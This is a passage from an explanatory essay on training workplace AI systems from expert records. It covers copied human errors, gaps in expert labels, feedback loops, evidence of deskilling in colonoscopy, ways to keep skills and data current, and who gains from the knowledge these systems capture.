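This rollout began in 2020 with an early GPT model. A more recent randomised trial at Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), also found that an assistant helped support agents finish chats faster. In that trial, customers gave higher ratings. *Verified, not generated* (2026) observes that AI has narrowed the gap between weak and strong workers where it supplied expertise the weaker ones lacked or was reliable at the task. But the results were uneven or harmful where users had to decide which advice to trust, as some Kenyan entrepreneurs did.

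### Copied mistakes and incomplete labels

A model trained to imitate people learns their consistent mistakes along with their skill. The nitrogen manager described earlier, whose mean squared error was 625, spreads 20 pounds per acre too much on average. Even if the records contained everything the manager takes into account, a model trained on the manager's rates could at best average out the random part of the error. It would still recommend 20 pounds per acre too much on every field, for a squared error of 400. To correct that, developers have to train the model on yields and prices instead.

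Outcomes are often missing or slow to arrive, so developers use experts' judgements as the correct answers. In 2021 Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues reported on an American hospital that evaluated five AI tools for radiology. The tools had impressive accuracy figures, but these measured agreement with experts' labels. When the hospital's managers looked into how the labels had been produced and tried the tools in practice, they found the tools less useful than they had expected from the figures. The researchers concluded that such labels contain experts' "know-what", their final answers, but leave out their "know-how". A radiologist may read a patient's history, compare older scans and question a doubtful finding, and a one-word label records little of this.

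Suppose a tool agrees with yes-or-no labels 95 per cent of the time, but only 85 per cent of the labels are right. The tool's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80 per cent, if it disagrees only with correct labels, to 90 per cent, if it disagrees only with wrong ones. More testing against the same labels would not narrow this range.

### How the data lose independent judgement

Once most people follow a system, records of what they do mainly contain its own advice. Suppose a farm has improved its drainage, so that the best rate has dropped from 180 kilograms per hectare to 150. Growers who decide for themselves notice the change and spread 150, but a share $w$ of growers still follow the old recommendation of 180. If developers train each new version on the average rate that growers spread, the recommendation after $n$ versions is still too high by

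$$30\,w^n.$$

After five versions, the error is less than 1 kilogram if half of the growers follow the system, but still about 18 kilograms if 90 per cent do.

Training on yields avoids this loop, but if every field gets the recommended rate, it runs into the problem of selective outcomes.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw early signs of the same risk. Top agents came to follow the assistant's suggestions as readily as everyone else, even though their work got slightly worse. Future versions would therefore have fewer original answers to learn from. They found no sign that the model deteriorated during the study, but the study covered less than a year of use in a business whose products changed little.

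### Whether skills fade

People may also lose skills they no longer practise. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced software that points out suspicious growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 unaided procedures before the change and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

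A fall of that size matters to patients, because those whose doctors find more adenomas are less likely to get bowel cancer later. But the study was not randomised, and it compared only three months before with three months after. The patients in the two periods may have differed, especially if doctors chose which ones to examine without AI. The confidence interval is also about as wide as it would be if all 1,443 procedures were independent, but only 19 doctors performed them, so the real uncertainty may be larger. Even if the drop is real, the doctors may have been less attentive without the software rather than less skilled.

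The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine. A later prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, was designed to look for both gains and losses among doctors with different levels of experience, measured by how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Trainees may well differ from experienced doctors. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) concluded that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in later colonoscopies, but their study was retrospective and covered only six doctors.

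The support agents seem to have learned from their assistant. When it broke down, they still handled chats faster than before they started using it, and those who had used it longer improved more. Agents who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no such gain. These estimates are imprecise because breakdowns were rare, and the breakdowns may have coincided with unusual chats. The contrast with colonoscopy is still plausible, because a suggested reply shows an agent a technique to reuse, while a box drawn around a growth may teach an experienced doctor little about how to search.

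### Keeping skills and data current

A hospital or firm can set aside a random sample of cases for practitioners to decide without seeing a recommendation. This gives them practice, shows whether their performance is slipping, and supplies data free of the system's influence. For a fall in adenoma detection from 28 to 22 per cent to be twice its standard error, a hospital would need about 415 unaided colonoscopies in each period. Ten doctors who each did 50 a year could provide them. Where working unaided would put patients at risk, the doctor can record a judgement before seeing the AI's. That should also help people learn. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an experiment in which students learned more when they tried maths problems before seeing a language model's answers.

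Growers can keep comparison plots where they don't follow the system's recommendation. In some strips, they spread a rate they chose before seeing the recommendation, which tests their judgement. In others, they spread a range of fixed rates so the system can still learn how the crop responds. On the field used earlier to derive the economically optimal rate, strips at 140, 170, 200, 230 and 260 pounds would lose an average of about \$17 per acre, so half an acre at each rate would cost the grower about \$42 a year.

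The override log needs a regular review as well, perhaps after each harvest or every quarter. Reviewers can group overrides by reason and decide which ones call for a new sensor, a correction to the model or more staff training. They should also check the knowledge they added earlier. If somebody drains the north-east corner, a rule that cuts its nitrogen rate becomes wrong, but the system keeps applying it every spring. Giving each rule a named owner and an expiry date would force someone to look at it again. Reviewers should also investigate when a common override suddenly stops, because the problem may have gone away or the staff may have given up reporting it.

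All these measures require the organisation to keep people who can judge the system's output. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) argues that firms need to retain the expertise that AI appears to replace, because somebody has to verify the AI's work. A firm that stops hiring beginners may save money for years before it runs short of experts who can check the system.

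### Who gains from captured knowledge

The case for transferring knowledge rests on productivity. Novices at the software company improved quickly, customers treated them more politely, and fewer of them quit. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the firm could have handled the same number of problems with 12 per cent fewer working hours. Unless better service brought in more requests, some of the benefit would have come from employing fewer people. The top agents had supplied many of the examples used to train the model but gained the least from it. Managers said that agents might earn larger bonuses at first, but that firms commonly raise targets when too many people meet them, which would be the ratchet effect again.

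*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin et al., 2026) follows a support worker who replaces an AI assistant's unsuitable reply with an exception for a customer in hardship. The employer logs the correction, saves it as a model answer, uses it to train the assistant, and builds the result into the next version. Each step makes it harder to tell who contributed what, and deleting the log after 90 days makes little difference if the firm has already trained a model on it. The worker's loss is clearest when they leave, because they keep the skill but lose access to the assistant, while the employer keeps using what they taught it.

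Ekelhart and colleagues propose recording each contribution's source and purpose when it enters the system, separating general skills from confidential details, and agreeing on a procedure for when someone leaves. They don't try to settle who should own what. Employers have a claim too, because they paid for the work and have clients' secrets to protect. The records would also help a reviewer find and remove outdated knowledge.

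Workers who expect to lose out may keep what they know to themselves. In a preliminary paper, *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 American workers a video about what AI can do. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a version explaining that employers can train such systems on records of their staff's work. Those workers said they would be less willing to document their work or share what they knew. The survey measured intentions, so actual behaviour might change less, or it might change more if jobs were visibly at stake.

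Seventy per cent of the workers who saw that version wanted the right to sell their own data, but the paper's economic model suggests this could backfire. Suppose two workers know the same things, and a system trained on either one's records is worth \$100,000 to the firm. Once one worker sells, the other's records add nothing, so each has a reason to undercut the other and the price falls towards zero. If they could only sell together, the firm would get nothing without an agreement, and with equal bargaining power the workers would get \$50,000 between them. Cullen and colleagues therefore favour collective ownership, though their model leaves out disagreements among the workers, such as whether the top agent should get more than a beginner.

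The effects may also differ between occupations. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) expect AI both to reduce the value of many people's expertise and to open skilled work to people who could not do it before. An assistant trained on a veteran support agent's conversations could improve the prospects of a new agent in Manila and worsen the veteran's.
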